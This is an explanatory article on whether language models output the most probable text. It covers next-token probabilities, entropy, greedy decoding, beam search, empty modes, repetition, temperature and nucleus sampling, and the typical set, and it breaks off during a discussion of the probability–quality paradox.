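# Do Language Models Write the Most Probable Text? Probability, Originality and the Limits of Machine Output

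## What probability does a language model assign to text?

A language model is a computer program that, given a piece of text, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn these probabilities from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. People therefore often describe their output as the most probable continuation of the preceding text, which can seem to imply that it must be predictable and unoriginal, and that it cannot go beyond what people have already written. This description combines several claims, some about single words and some about whole texts, and distinguishing them requires a little probability theory.

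### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used models including OLMo 2, whose weights and training data are public. OLMo 2's vocabulary has 100,278 tokens, and on ordinary web text a token covered 4.79 characters on average.

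Given the text so far, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A set of probabilities like this, one for every possible next token, is called a distribution. Powers of e are always positive, so softmax gives even a token that would look odd in that place a probability above zero.

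The network's computation stops there. Something else has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again for the next one, and this procedure is decoding. The two simplest kinds are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. (Other methods reshape or trim the distribution before drawing from it.)

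Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a language model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.25, and "roof" and "wall" 0.125 each, with a negligible amount left for everything else.

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal | Greedy decoding, 1,000 runs | Sampling, 1,000 runs (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1,000 | 500 |
| floor | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 | 250 |
| roof | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0 | 125 |
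| wall | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0 | 125 |

Both columns have the same probabilities. Greedy decoding gives "mat" every time, while sampling gives "mat" half the time and a lower-ranked token the other half.

The surprisal in the table is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, measured in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The entropy of the distribution is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Someone who asks "Is it mat?", then "Is it floor?", then "Is it roof?" will therefore need 1.75 questions on average to find out how the sentence went on. Four equally probable endings would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and a certain ending would have an entropy of zero.

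### From one token to a whole text

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a text of any length. It is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, insist on also including the probability that the text stops after its last token, which many papers leave out. Models handle this with a special end marker in the vocabulary.

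If the most probable token after "mat" is a full stop, at 0.25, and the end marker follows the full stop with probability 0.5, then the complete continuation "mat." has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5, or one in sixteen. Its surprisal is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits, since logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. Without the end marker, the product is one in eight, which is the probability that the continuation begins with "mat.", whatever follows. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls this the prefix probability and defines a language model as a distribution over complete strings.

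A model's next-token distributions define a proper distribution over finished texts only if the probability of never reaching the end marker is zero. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads and the sequence never ends. If it lands tails, each further step either adds another tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step sum to one, but those of all the finite sequences sum to only one half, because the endless run of heads has the other half.

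Long texts have tiny probabilities under any model with some uncertainty. At an average of 2 bits per token, a 500-token answer has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, or a probability of roughly one in 10³⁰¹. Dull answers have tiny probabilities too, so a low probability for a whole text means little unless it is compared with the probabilities of other texts of similar length.

With the chain rule, a language model has at least three uses, all listed in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021): evaluating how likely a given text is, sampling new texts, and searching for the most likely text. The common description of language models assumes that they search for the most likely text. Anyone who runs a model can choose among these uses, and the choice doesn't depend on how the model got its probabilities.

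### Shannon's guessing game

The idea is much older than neural language models. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a source of text as a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities depending on the symbols before it, and defined entropy as a measure of how much choice such a process involves. To show how closely such a process could approximate English, Shannon generated some text by chance. He opened a book at random and noted a word, opened it at another page and read until the same word appeared, wrote down the word that followed, and repeated the step with the new word. One result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly grammatical even though each word was chosen using only the word before it.

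Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had a person predict text instead. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 letters (69%) right on the first try. In further rounds, the subject kept guessing each letter until correct. From the number of guesses needed, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English has an entropy of roughly one bit per letter when the preceding hundred or so letters are taken into account, compared with 4.7 bits for letters picked at random with equal probability.

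Shannon used the same kind of statistics in two ways. In 1948 he generated random English by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, so rare words appeared about as often as they do in ordinary English. In 1951 he described an ideal guesser that names the most probable letter first and works down the list. Sampling descends fairly directly from the first procedure and greedy decoding from the second, and a machine can do either with the same table of probabilities.

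Scheibner and colleagues repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models, measuring the surprisal of each actual next token instead of counting guesses. For web text, average surprisal kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, a hundred times the longest context Shannon's subject had. Poems stayed harder to predict than web pages or encyclopedia articles.

### What training aims at

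Scheibner and colleagues also remark that training a large language model essentially optimises its performance at Shannon's game. At each position in a training text, the model produces its distribution, and the training program calculates the surprisal of the actual next token. The program then moves to the next position with the real text as context, even if the model gave a different token a higher probability. The average of these surprisals is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce it.

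The average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in which people continue the text, so exaggerating the probability of the most likely word increases it. For example, if people finish the sentence about the cat with "mat", "floor", "roof" and "wall" in the proportions 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.75 bits. A model that gives "mat" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a surprisal of 0.04 bits in half the cases and 6.64 bits in the other half, for an average of 3.34 bits. This is worse than the 2 bits for a model that gives each word 0.25. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 1, its loss is infinite because it gives the other words a probability of 0.

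These figures follow from an identity that *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) states for next-token training: cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example, the entropy of the data is 1.75 bits. The divergence is 0 for the matching model, 0.25 for the even one and 1.59 for the one that concentrates its probability on the most common ending. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy depends on how people finish the sentence.

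The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the whole distribution, including the rare endings. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this as a proposition, with "The food was" as its example. "Delicious", "expensive" and "bland" are all reasonable next words, and the best predictor gives each its true probability. The paper also notes that real training does not reach this optimum, because the data, the network and the optimisation all have limits.

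When base models miss the optimum, they seem on average to spread probability too widely rather than exaggerate the peak. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved that once cross-entropy training has settled, a model's average entropy on its training data equals its average loss. Combined with the identity above, this means that whatever the model has failed to learn appears as extra spread in its predictions. They tested the result on OLMo 2 models of several sizes and on the older Pythia family, and found a close match, although training runs usually stop before they have fully settled. They concluded that pretrained models tend to give some probability to tokens that would not occur there in the data, rather than overrate the likely ones.

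Scheibner and colleagues had already found that average entropy and average loss agree at long contexts in three of their four models. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, entropy was lower than loss, a sign of overconfidence on that text. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only the data that a model last trained on. The proof also shows that the agreement in the other three models is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because entropy and loss will match in a settled model even if the model is still far from the data.

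A model trained only on this kind of prediction is called a base model. It continues the text in its prompt, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Developers of chat systems then give the model further training, called post-training, on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check. The resulting model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it is no longer trained only to match text that people wrote. This is relevant to how similar the answers of chat systems are.

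### Readings of "the most probable continuation"

The claim that a language model outputs the most probable continuation can now mean at least four things.

The claim that a language model writes the most probable text can mean that, at each step, the model outputs the token it ranked first. This is called greedy decoding. Under it, a model that ranks "mat" first after "The cat sat on the" always writes "mat". In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi come close to this reading when they write that agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, act by "predicting the most likely action name". Elsewhere they describe the output as a sample, which shows how easily a writer can switch between readings.

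The claim can also be about the whole text, meaning that no other complete continuation has a higher probability. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, call this text the mode, define it as the maximum over all possible strings, and point out that greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find it. The cat sentence shows why. The greedy continuation, "mat.", had a probability of 0.0625. If "floor" leads to a full stop with probability 0.8, and the end marker again follows with probability 0.5, then "floor." has probability 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is higher than the probability of "mat." even though "floor" is the less probable first token, so greedy decoding has missed the mode.

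A looser meaning is that the text is a typical draw from the model's distribution. "Typical" is a technical term here and does not mean most probable. Suppose we sample the end of the cat sentence 100 times and write the endings down as a sequence. The single most probable sequence is "mat" 100 times, with a surprisal of 100 bits. But nearly all sampled sequences have about 50 mats, 25 floors and a dozen or so each of roofs and walls, with a surprisal near 175 bits, which is 100 times the entropy of a single ending. Each of these sequences is vastly less probable than the all-mat sequence, but there are about 2¹⁷⁵ of them, and together they hold almost all the probability. They are called the typical set. Shannon proved in 1948 that for sufficiently long sequences from a statistically uniform source, the surprisal per symbol is almost certain to be very close to the entropy per symbol. Real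 prose shifts topic and style, so the theorem fits it less neatly than it fits repeated draws from one distribution.

Under the last of the four readings, the output resembles what is common in the training corpus, regardless of the model's own probabilities. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest something like this when they describe a model as predicting what is likely "according to its model of the statistics of human language". But how common a word is in a corpus differs from how probable it is after a given prompt. By the word counts that Shannon used in 1951, "the" is the most frequent word in English, making up about 7% of text, yet it is close to impossible right after "The cat sat on the", where the far rarer "mat" has a probability of one half. Whether a text counts as common also depends on whether one counts exact wordings, sentence patterns, plots or opinions.

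The claim that a language model cannot produce anything outside its corpus often accompanies these four readings. It concerns what is possible, whereas they concern what is likely or usual, and it too depends on whether "outside the corpus" refers to wordings or to ideas. Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a milder version. They accept that agents built on language models already produce new, surprising and valuable results by combining familiar ideas and exploring an existing field. But they argue that such agents cannot yet transform a field the way the first non-Euclidean geometry did, because a system that samples from a probabilistic model of human language remains "subject to the same human limits".

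## Do language models output the most probable text?

A language model outputs its top-ranked token at every step only when it uses greedy decoding. Text longer than a short answer is rarely the mode, which is the most probable of all complete continuations. When researchers found the mode, it was often an empty text.

### Greedy decoding and the mode

Greedy decoding missed the mode in the sentence about the cat, and a smaller example shows why. Suppose a model can write only three texts, each two tokens long: "ab" with probability 0.44, "ba" with 0.28 and "bb" with 0.28. The mode is "ab". The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it, so "b" has 0.56 and "a" has 0.44. Greedy decoding therefore starts with "b", which rules out "ab". The next token is equally likely to be "a" or "b", and either choice gives a text with a probability of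 0.28.

"b" comes first because two texts of middling probability share it. Real language has many openings like this. Many sentences can begin with "The", so a high probability for "The" is weak evidence that any one of them is especially probable.

Sampling will rarely produce the most probable long text either, just as 100 draws for the cat sentence will hardly ever all give "mat". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a text in which the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. About one random draw in 270 would produce seven top tokens in a row, and about one in 5 × 10³⁴ would produce 100.

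### Searching for the mode

Beam search lowers the risk of missing the mode by keeping several partial texts at once, and the number it keeps is called the beam size. At each step, the program extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary, adds the logarithm of the new token's probability to that text's running total, and keeps the texts with the highest totals. A text that has reached the end marker stays in the list but is not extended further. The search stops when the text with the highest total is finished. A beam size of 1 is greedy decoding. With a beam size of 2, the program in the example above keeps both "a" and "b" after the first step, then compares all three texts and returns "ab".

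*Large Language Models* (2026) describes another version, which picks the most probable pair of tokens instead of the most probable single token. A vocabulary like OLMo 2's allows about ten billion pairs, so in practice the program considers only a shortlist of high-ranking tokens for the first token in the pair.

These methods are not guaranteed to find the mode, because the program may drop a partial text that would have led to it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied how often this happens in machine translation. They could not check every possible translation, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

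They solved this problem by using the fact that a partial text can only become less probable as it grows, because each added token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. The program first runs beam search and records the probability of the result. It then explores the possible translations one branch at a time, abandoning any branch whose probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. When the search ends, the best translation found is the exact mode. They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a translation model of the time and scored the German output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

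| Decoding | Missed the mode | Empty output | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation, or mode, was empty except for the end marker. The mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better model had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search with a beam size of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam size of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems worked only because their search made the right number of errors.

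An empty text can be the most probable output even when its probability is very small. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bomb that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. (MAP decoding means choosing the mode.) The translation model gave the empty text a probability of about one in 2,700, while the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had about one in 15,000. Sampling from the model would almost always have produced some text, but the probability was spread over so many possible wordings that no single one was as probable as the empty text.

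They then ran exact search on much larger models, using 1,000 instructions from a public collection. LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion adjustable numbers, had an empty mode for 70.7% of the prompts. Other groups had trained it further on instructions and full replies to make Alpaca, which had an empty mode for 16% of prompts, and Guanaco, which had one for 7.7%. Some of the non-empty modes were no more useful. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts. Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. All three models gave an empty answer a tiny probability, with a geometric mean of about one in 9,000 for LLaMA, one in 56,000 for Alpaca and one in 400,000 for Guanaco.

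These models are old and small by 2026 standards, and Yoshida and colleagues could not run the search on even the largest public models of the time, so we can't assume the percentages hold for current chat systems. Empty modes were less common in Guanaco than in LLaMA, which suggests that post-training makes them rarer, though all three models share one origin.

### Why a perfect model can have a bad mode

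Yoshida and colleagues argue that even if a model matched its training data perfectly, its most probable text could still be junk, as long as the data contained a little junk.

Suppose there are N good texts and M junk texts, equally probable within each group, and a fraction ε of the training examples is junk. A perfect model gives each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each junk text a probability of ε/M. The most probable text is junk once ε exceeds M/(M + N).

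Suppose there are 10 junk texts. If the task is to translate a simple sentence with 20 good translations, a junk text is the most probable output only when more than a third of the examples are junk. If the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, there might be 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and a junk text is the most probable output once about 8 in 10³⁰ examples are junk. One junk example in a trillion would be far more than enough, yet someone sampling from that model would see junk only about once in a trillion draws.

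The argument predicts that as the number of good answers grows, the most probable output will more often be empty, even if the model becomes less likely to write nothing. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in their Chinese–English translation model. With longer source sentences, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the empty translation was more often the most probable one, because the number of ways to translate a sentence grew faster than the probability of the empty translation fell.

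Real training data contain such junk. In his thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) looked at a widely used collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs match a German text with an empty English one. At that rate, if a sentence has more than about 256 equally good translations, the empty text is more probable than any one of them. Eight independent either-or choices of wording are enough to produce 256 translations.

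But developers can filter out empty examples, and a perfect model of the filtered data would give an empty text no probability. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, point out that the translation models whose most probable output was often empty were trained without any empty translations. Yoshida answers that filtering leaves other faulty examples in the data. The parliamentary data, for instance, pair a whole German clause, "Und der Liedtext geht weiter:", with the single word "And". A model trained on translations that break off after one word could plausibly give some probability to translations that break off before the first. This is a fair point about generalisation, but the original claim was about a perfect model.

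In at least one case, the model was clearly wrong. Yoshida and colleagues adapted GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. The stories were clean, but the model gave an empty ending a probability of four or five in 10,000 on average, and the empty ending was the mode for 28.7% of the stories. They attributed this to behavior left over from GPT-2's original training. The junk argument shows that a bad mode doesn't prove the model is bad, but the bad modes found so far probably come from both junk in the training data and errors in the model.

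Kulikov and colleagues tried to separate the causes using a set of sequences small enough to search completely. With seven tokens and a maximum length of ten, there were about 12 million possible sequences. They built artificial sources whose true probabilities they knew, drew training examples from a source, trained a small network on them and decoded from the network. At each stage, they measured how far down the ranking they had to go to recover the most probable sequences from an earlier stage. Drawing the examples lost some of the ranking before any training took place. The loss was greatest when the source mixed regular structure with arbitrary exceptions, which they consider closest to real data. Training sometimes reversed part of the loss and sometimes added to it.

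### How little probability the mode holds

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) examined the empty translations by asking what share of a model's probability the mode represents, and whether it makes sense to judge a model by it. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence.

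On news sentences, the different English–German and German–English translations among those 1,000 draws together accounted for only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, they accounted for less than 1%. All 1,000 draws were different for 47% of the English sentences translated into German and 87% of the Nepali sentences translated into English. The draws included the beam search output for fewer than half of the English–German sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the sentences in the other two languages. When an empty translation appeared among the draws, it appeared 1.2 times in 1,000 on average.

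They also compared the output with human translations. On sentences from the same sources as the training data, random draws had about the right length and reproduced word frequencies and word order fairly well. Beam search usually gave shorter translations, and its word choice differed more from the training data. They concluded that a mode with so little probability is "essentially arbitrary", and that critics had blamed the models for faults that came from searching for the mode.

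A single random draw is still a worse translation, on average, than the output of beam search. Across the six directions, single draws averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of agreement with a human translation, against 28.6 for beam search. But Eikema and Aziz matched beam search by taking 30 draws, measuring how similar each was to the others, and outputting the one that was most similar on average. This procedure, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, scored 28.8. A stray empty text does no harm, because it resembles none of the other draws. Choosing the mode is the special case in which similarity counts only when two texts are identical, and hardly anyone judges translations that way.

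Yoshida agrees with judging a model by its whole distribution, but does not accept that modes are bad because they are improbable. If that were the explanation, the most probable text of any given length should be bad too, since it is also very improbable. That text is usually fine in the cases people have checked.

### When the most probable text is a good one

Yoshida and colleagues repeated their exact search with the output fixed at lengths of up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a full sentence, the results were almost always fluent and relevant. In one of their stories, a girl called Sarah gets a telescope and goes out every night to look at the sky. Across all lengths, the adapted GPT-2's most probable continuation was to add nothing. At six tokens (including the end marker) it was "Sarah never looked back", and at 12 it was "Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky", both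 acceptable endings though probably unsurprising ones.

Stahlberg and Byrne had seen something similar. On the sentences for which the search was feasible, the most probable translation with the same length as the human one scored 37.9 on BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search. A more thorough search therefore improved the result at the right length, but a real system does not know the length of the human translation in advance.

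The kind of task matters a great deal. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, while the prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally open-ended. This fits the junk argument, since the probability is split among fewer good texts when a question has one short answer. Wiher and colleagues found a similar divide when they compared decoding methods on five tasks. Searching for high-probability text worked better than sampling in translation and other tasks where the input largely determines the output, but worse in story writing.

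The mode can also be better than anything sampling is likely to produce. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that has learned 100-word stories in which one word in ten is misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any single misspelling, so the mode has no misspellings. Searching for the mode removes errors that are individually rare and come in many varieties. Real data contain such errors, but they also contain junk that sampling would produce only rarely.

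The mode removes unusual word choices in the same way. Yoshida gives the example of a four-word sentence in which each position has one common word with a 10% probability and 90 rarer words with 1% each. About two thirds of random draws contain only rarer words. The mode contains only common words, which happens in just one draw in 10,000. Readers may want this in technical documentation, but probably not in fiction. People who call machine writing bland seem to have this kind of "most probable text" in mind. Their description fits the mode in this example, but it would be wrong about nearly every text the model produced by sampling.

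Yoshida and colleagues also tried to reach good high-probability answers from LLaMA-7B without retraining it. They trained a small program to predict whether a partial text would turn into an acceptable answer, and used its predictions to steer beam search. Human raters preferred the steered answers in 55% of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%. Part of this gain may have come from a general improvement in quality, since they trained the program on an automatic quality score as well as on examples of junk.

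### Repetition

In longer open-ended text, searching for high probability causes a different problem, repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By this measure, 73.66% of passages from greedy decoding were repetitive, compared with 28.94% from beam search with a beam size of 16 and 0.28% of passages written by people. In one of their examples, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university.

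The repetition comes from a feedback loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the great majority of phrases they tried, the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it appears. Once a decoding method that always favours high probability has repeated a phrase a few times, it keeps repeating it. Larger beams reduced repetition, but mainly because they produced shorter texts. At beam sizes of 64 and above, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt, much like the translation models whose most probable output was empty.

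Human-written passages had a much lower probability per token than the repetitive ones from beam search, so a more thorough search for probable text would have moved further away from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a basic property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep choosing less probable, more informative words. They thought that larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to fix the problem.

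GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards, and its rate of repetition is outdated. But *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes repetitive and overly predictable text as a frequent result of always picking the most probable option. It also notes that greedy decoding remains widely used.

### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Sampling from GPT-2's unaltered probabilities avoided the loops, but the text tended to be incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blamed what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. Over a few hundred tokens, sampling will pick several from the tail, and each odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Most systems that sample therefore allow the probabilities to be adjusted first.

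To apply a temperature, the program divides the network's score for each token by the temperature before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, each probability is squared before rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal.

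Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, instead keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least a chosen threshold p, then rescales and draws in the same way. The table applies these settings to the sentence about the cat.

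| Next token | Unaltered (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| roof | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| wall | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |

Top-k and top-p keep the same tokens here, because "mat" and "floor" have a combined probability of 0.75, which passes the 0.7 threshold. They keep different numbers of tokens when the model is more or less certain. If one token has a probability of 0.97, top-p keeps only that token, while top-k still keeps two. If a hundred nouns are about equally likely, top-p keeps about seventy of them, while top-k still keeps two. This is why Holtzman and colleagues preferred a probability threshold to a fixed number of tokens.

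Their measurements for GPT-2 Large show how the settings affect whole passages. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each token was as unpredictable as a random pick from 12 equally probable tokens.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
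| Beam search, size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unaltered sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in perplexity. Greedy decoding and beam search were far too predictable, and unaltered sampling was too unpredictable, which fits the suspicion about the tail. Someone who had seen only this model's greedy output could easily have concluded that language models write obvious text, but with nucleus sampling the same model was slightly less predictable than people are.

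Lowering the temperature does not lead to the most probable text. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which can miss that text too. In the example with "ab", "ba" and "bb", a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with "b" from 0.56 to 0.62, so the chance of writing "ab", the most probable text, falls from 0.44 to 0.38. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole texts would instead raise it to 0.55. This is a different operation that takes much more computation, and some researchers use it to improve reasoning.

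### What current products allow

The makers of chat systems choose the decoding settings, and most users of the ordinary apps never see them. Programmers who use the models through a company's interface could once set the temperature and top-p freely, but OpenAI has restricted this for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

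In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a programmer quotes the error message received after requesting a temperature of 0.1: the model accepts only the default value of 1. A table in another forum discussion, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally allowing no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts both temperature and top-p when its reasoning is switched off. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 offered programmers control over how much the model reasons and how detailed its answers are, along with a "pro" mode that does more work before returning a single answer, but it did not mention temperature or top-p.

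These are one company's products, and some of the details come from its customers. But with the temperature fixed at 1, the system samples from the model's own probabilities, perhaps after some trimming that isn't described in the error message. A programmer can't turn the temperature down to make such a model write its top-ranked token every time, as greedy decoding would. The output may still be close to that of greedy decoding if the model puts nearly all of its probability on one token at most steps.

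## How unpredictable is generated text?

A long text sampled from a language model is almost never the most probable one, but that alone doesn't make it hard to predict. The difficulty depends on who is predicting and whether they are trying to predict the exact words or only the content.

### The typical set

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues explain the idea with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of about 6.5 in 10²³. Someone who had made 100 flips every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 35,000 of ever seeing it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, at about 6 in 10³⁰. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time.

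The typical set contains every sequence of a given length whose surprisal per symbol is within a chosen margin of the entropy. The coin's entropy is 0.97 bits per flip. With a margin of 0.06 bits, the typical set consists of all sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which make up about 97% of runs. A run of 100 heads has a surprisal of only 0.74 bits per flip, so it is outside the set even though it is more probable than any sequence inside.

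The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal per token is within a chosen margin of the entropy per token. However small the margin, this set holds nearly all the probability for long enough sequences. If a language model averages h bits of entropy per token, the set contains roughly 2^(hn) texts of n tokens, all with comparable probabilities. At 1 bit per token, a 300-token answer is one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even at 0.2 bits per token, which would be very predictable text, a 500-token answer is one of about 10³⁰.

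These numbers are huge, but they are a tiny share of what someone could write. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) show that a model's typical texts become a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts as length increases. They assume only that the model's entropy stays some fixed amount below that of a source that picks every grammatical text with equal probability. So a model would practically never write most possible pages, even though nobody could guess its next page.

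### Equipartition for language models

Shannon's theorem about typical sequences, now called the asymptotic equipartition property, covers sources whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in full in any single long sample. Language models don't meet these conditions. One reason is that generation stops at the end marker, so a finished text shows only part of the model's behavior.

Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version that does without them. Suppose a program samples a text of n tokens, drawing token yᵢ from the distribution pᵢ. As n grows, the difference between the following two averages almost certainly becomes very small:

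- the average surprisal, −(1/n) Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)
- the average entropy of the distributions, (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ)

The first average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. The two averages converge because the expected surprisal of each draw equals the entropy of the distribution it comes from, whatever the earlier text was. Over a long text, the differences between surprisal and entropy average out toward zero. The proof requires that the calculation use the distributions the program sampled from, after any trimming, and that every token it can draw have a probability above some fixed minimum, such as one in ten billion.

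The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount of unpredictability, because the average entropy depends on the text. If a sampled story turns into a list of the months, its surprisal and its entropy both fall. If it gets stuck in a loop, both approach zero. The estimate 2^(hn) is good only when h is similar across the texts a model might write. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that human writing varies too, with substantial differences in total surprisal between individual stories in a fiction corpus.

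Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The surprisal of each model's own text stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT both had a surprisal several standard deviations higher than Llama's own text would have. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had a lower surprisal than Llama's own text would, evidently because Llama had memorised them. It gave each next token of *Alice* a probability of about 99%. At that rate, random sampling would still depart from the book after about 100 tokens on average.

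### The probability–quality paradox

In experiments with older models, people preferred more probable text, but only up to a point. Beyond it, ratings fell as probability rose. This is surprising because a model trained on human writing should give high probability to human-like text, and researchers called it the probability–quality paradox.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of the distribution, because text with much more surprisal would be hard to follow and text with much less would tell the reader little. They tested this with a version of GPT-2 adapted to write stories and a version of BART adapted to summarise news. They used several decoding methods, from greedy decoding to unaltered sampling, and asked five people to judge each of 200 texts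 per method and task. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random draws.

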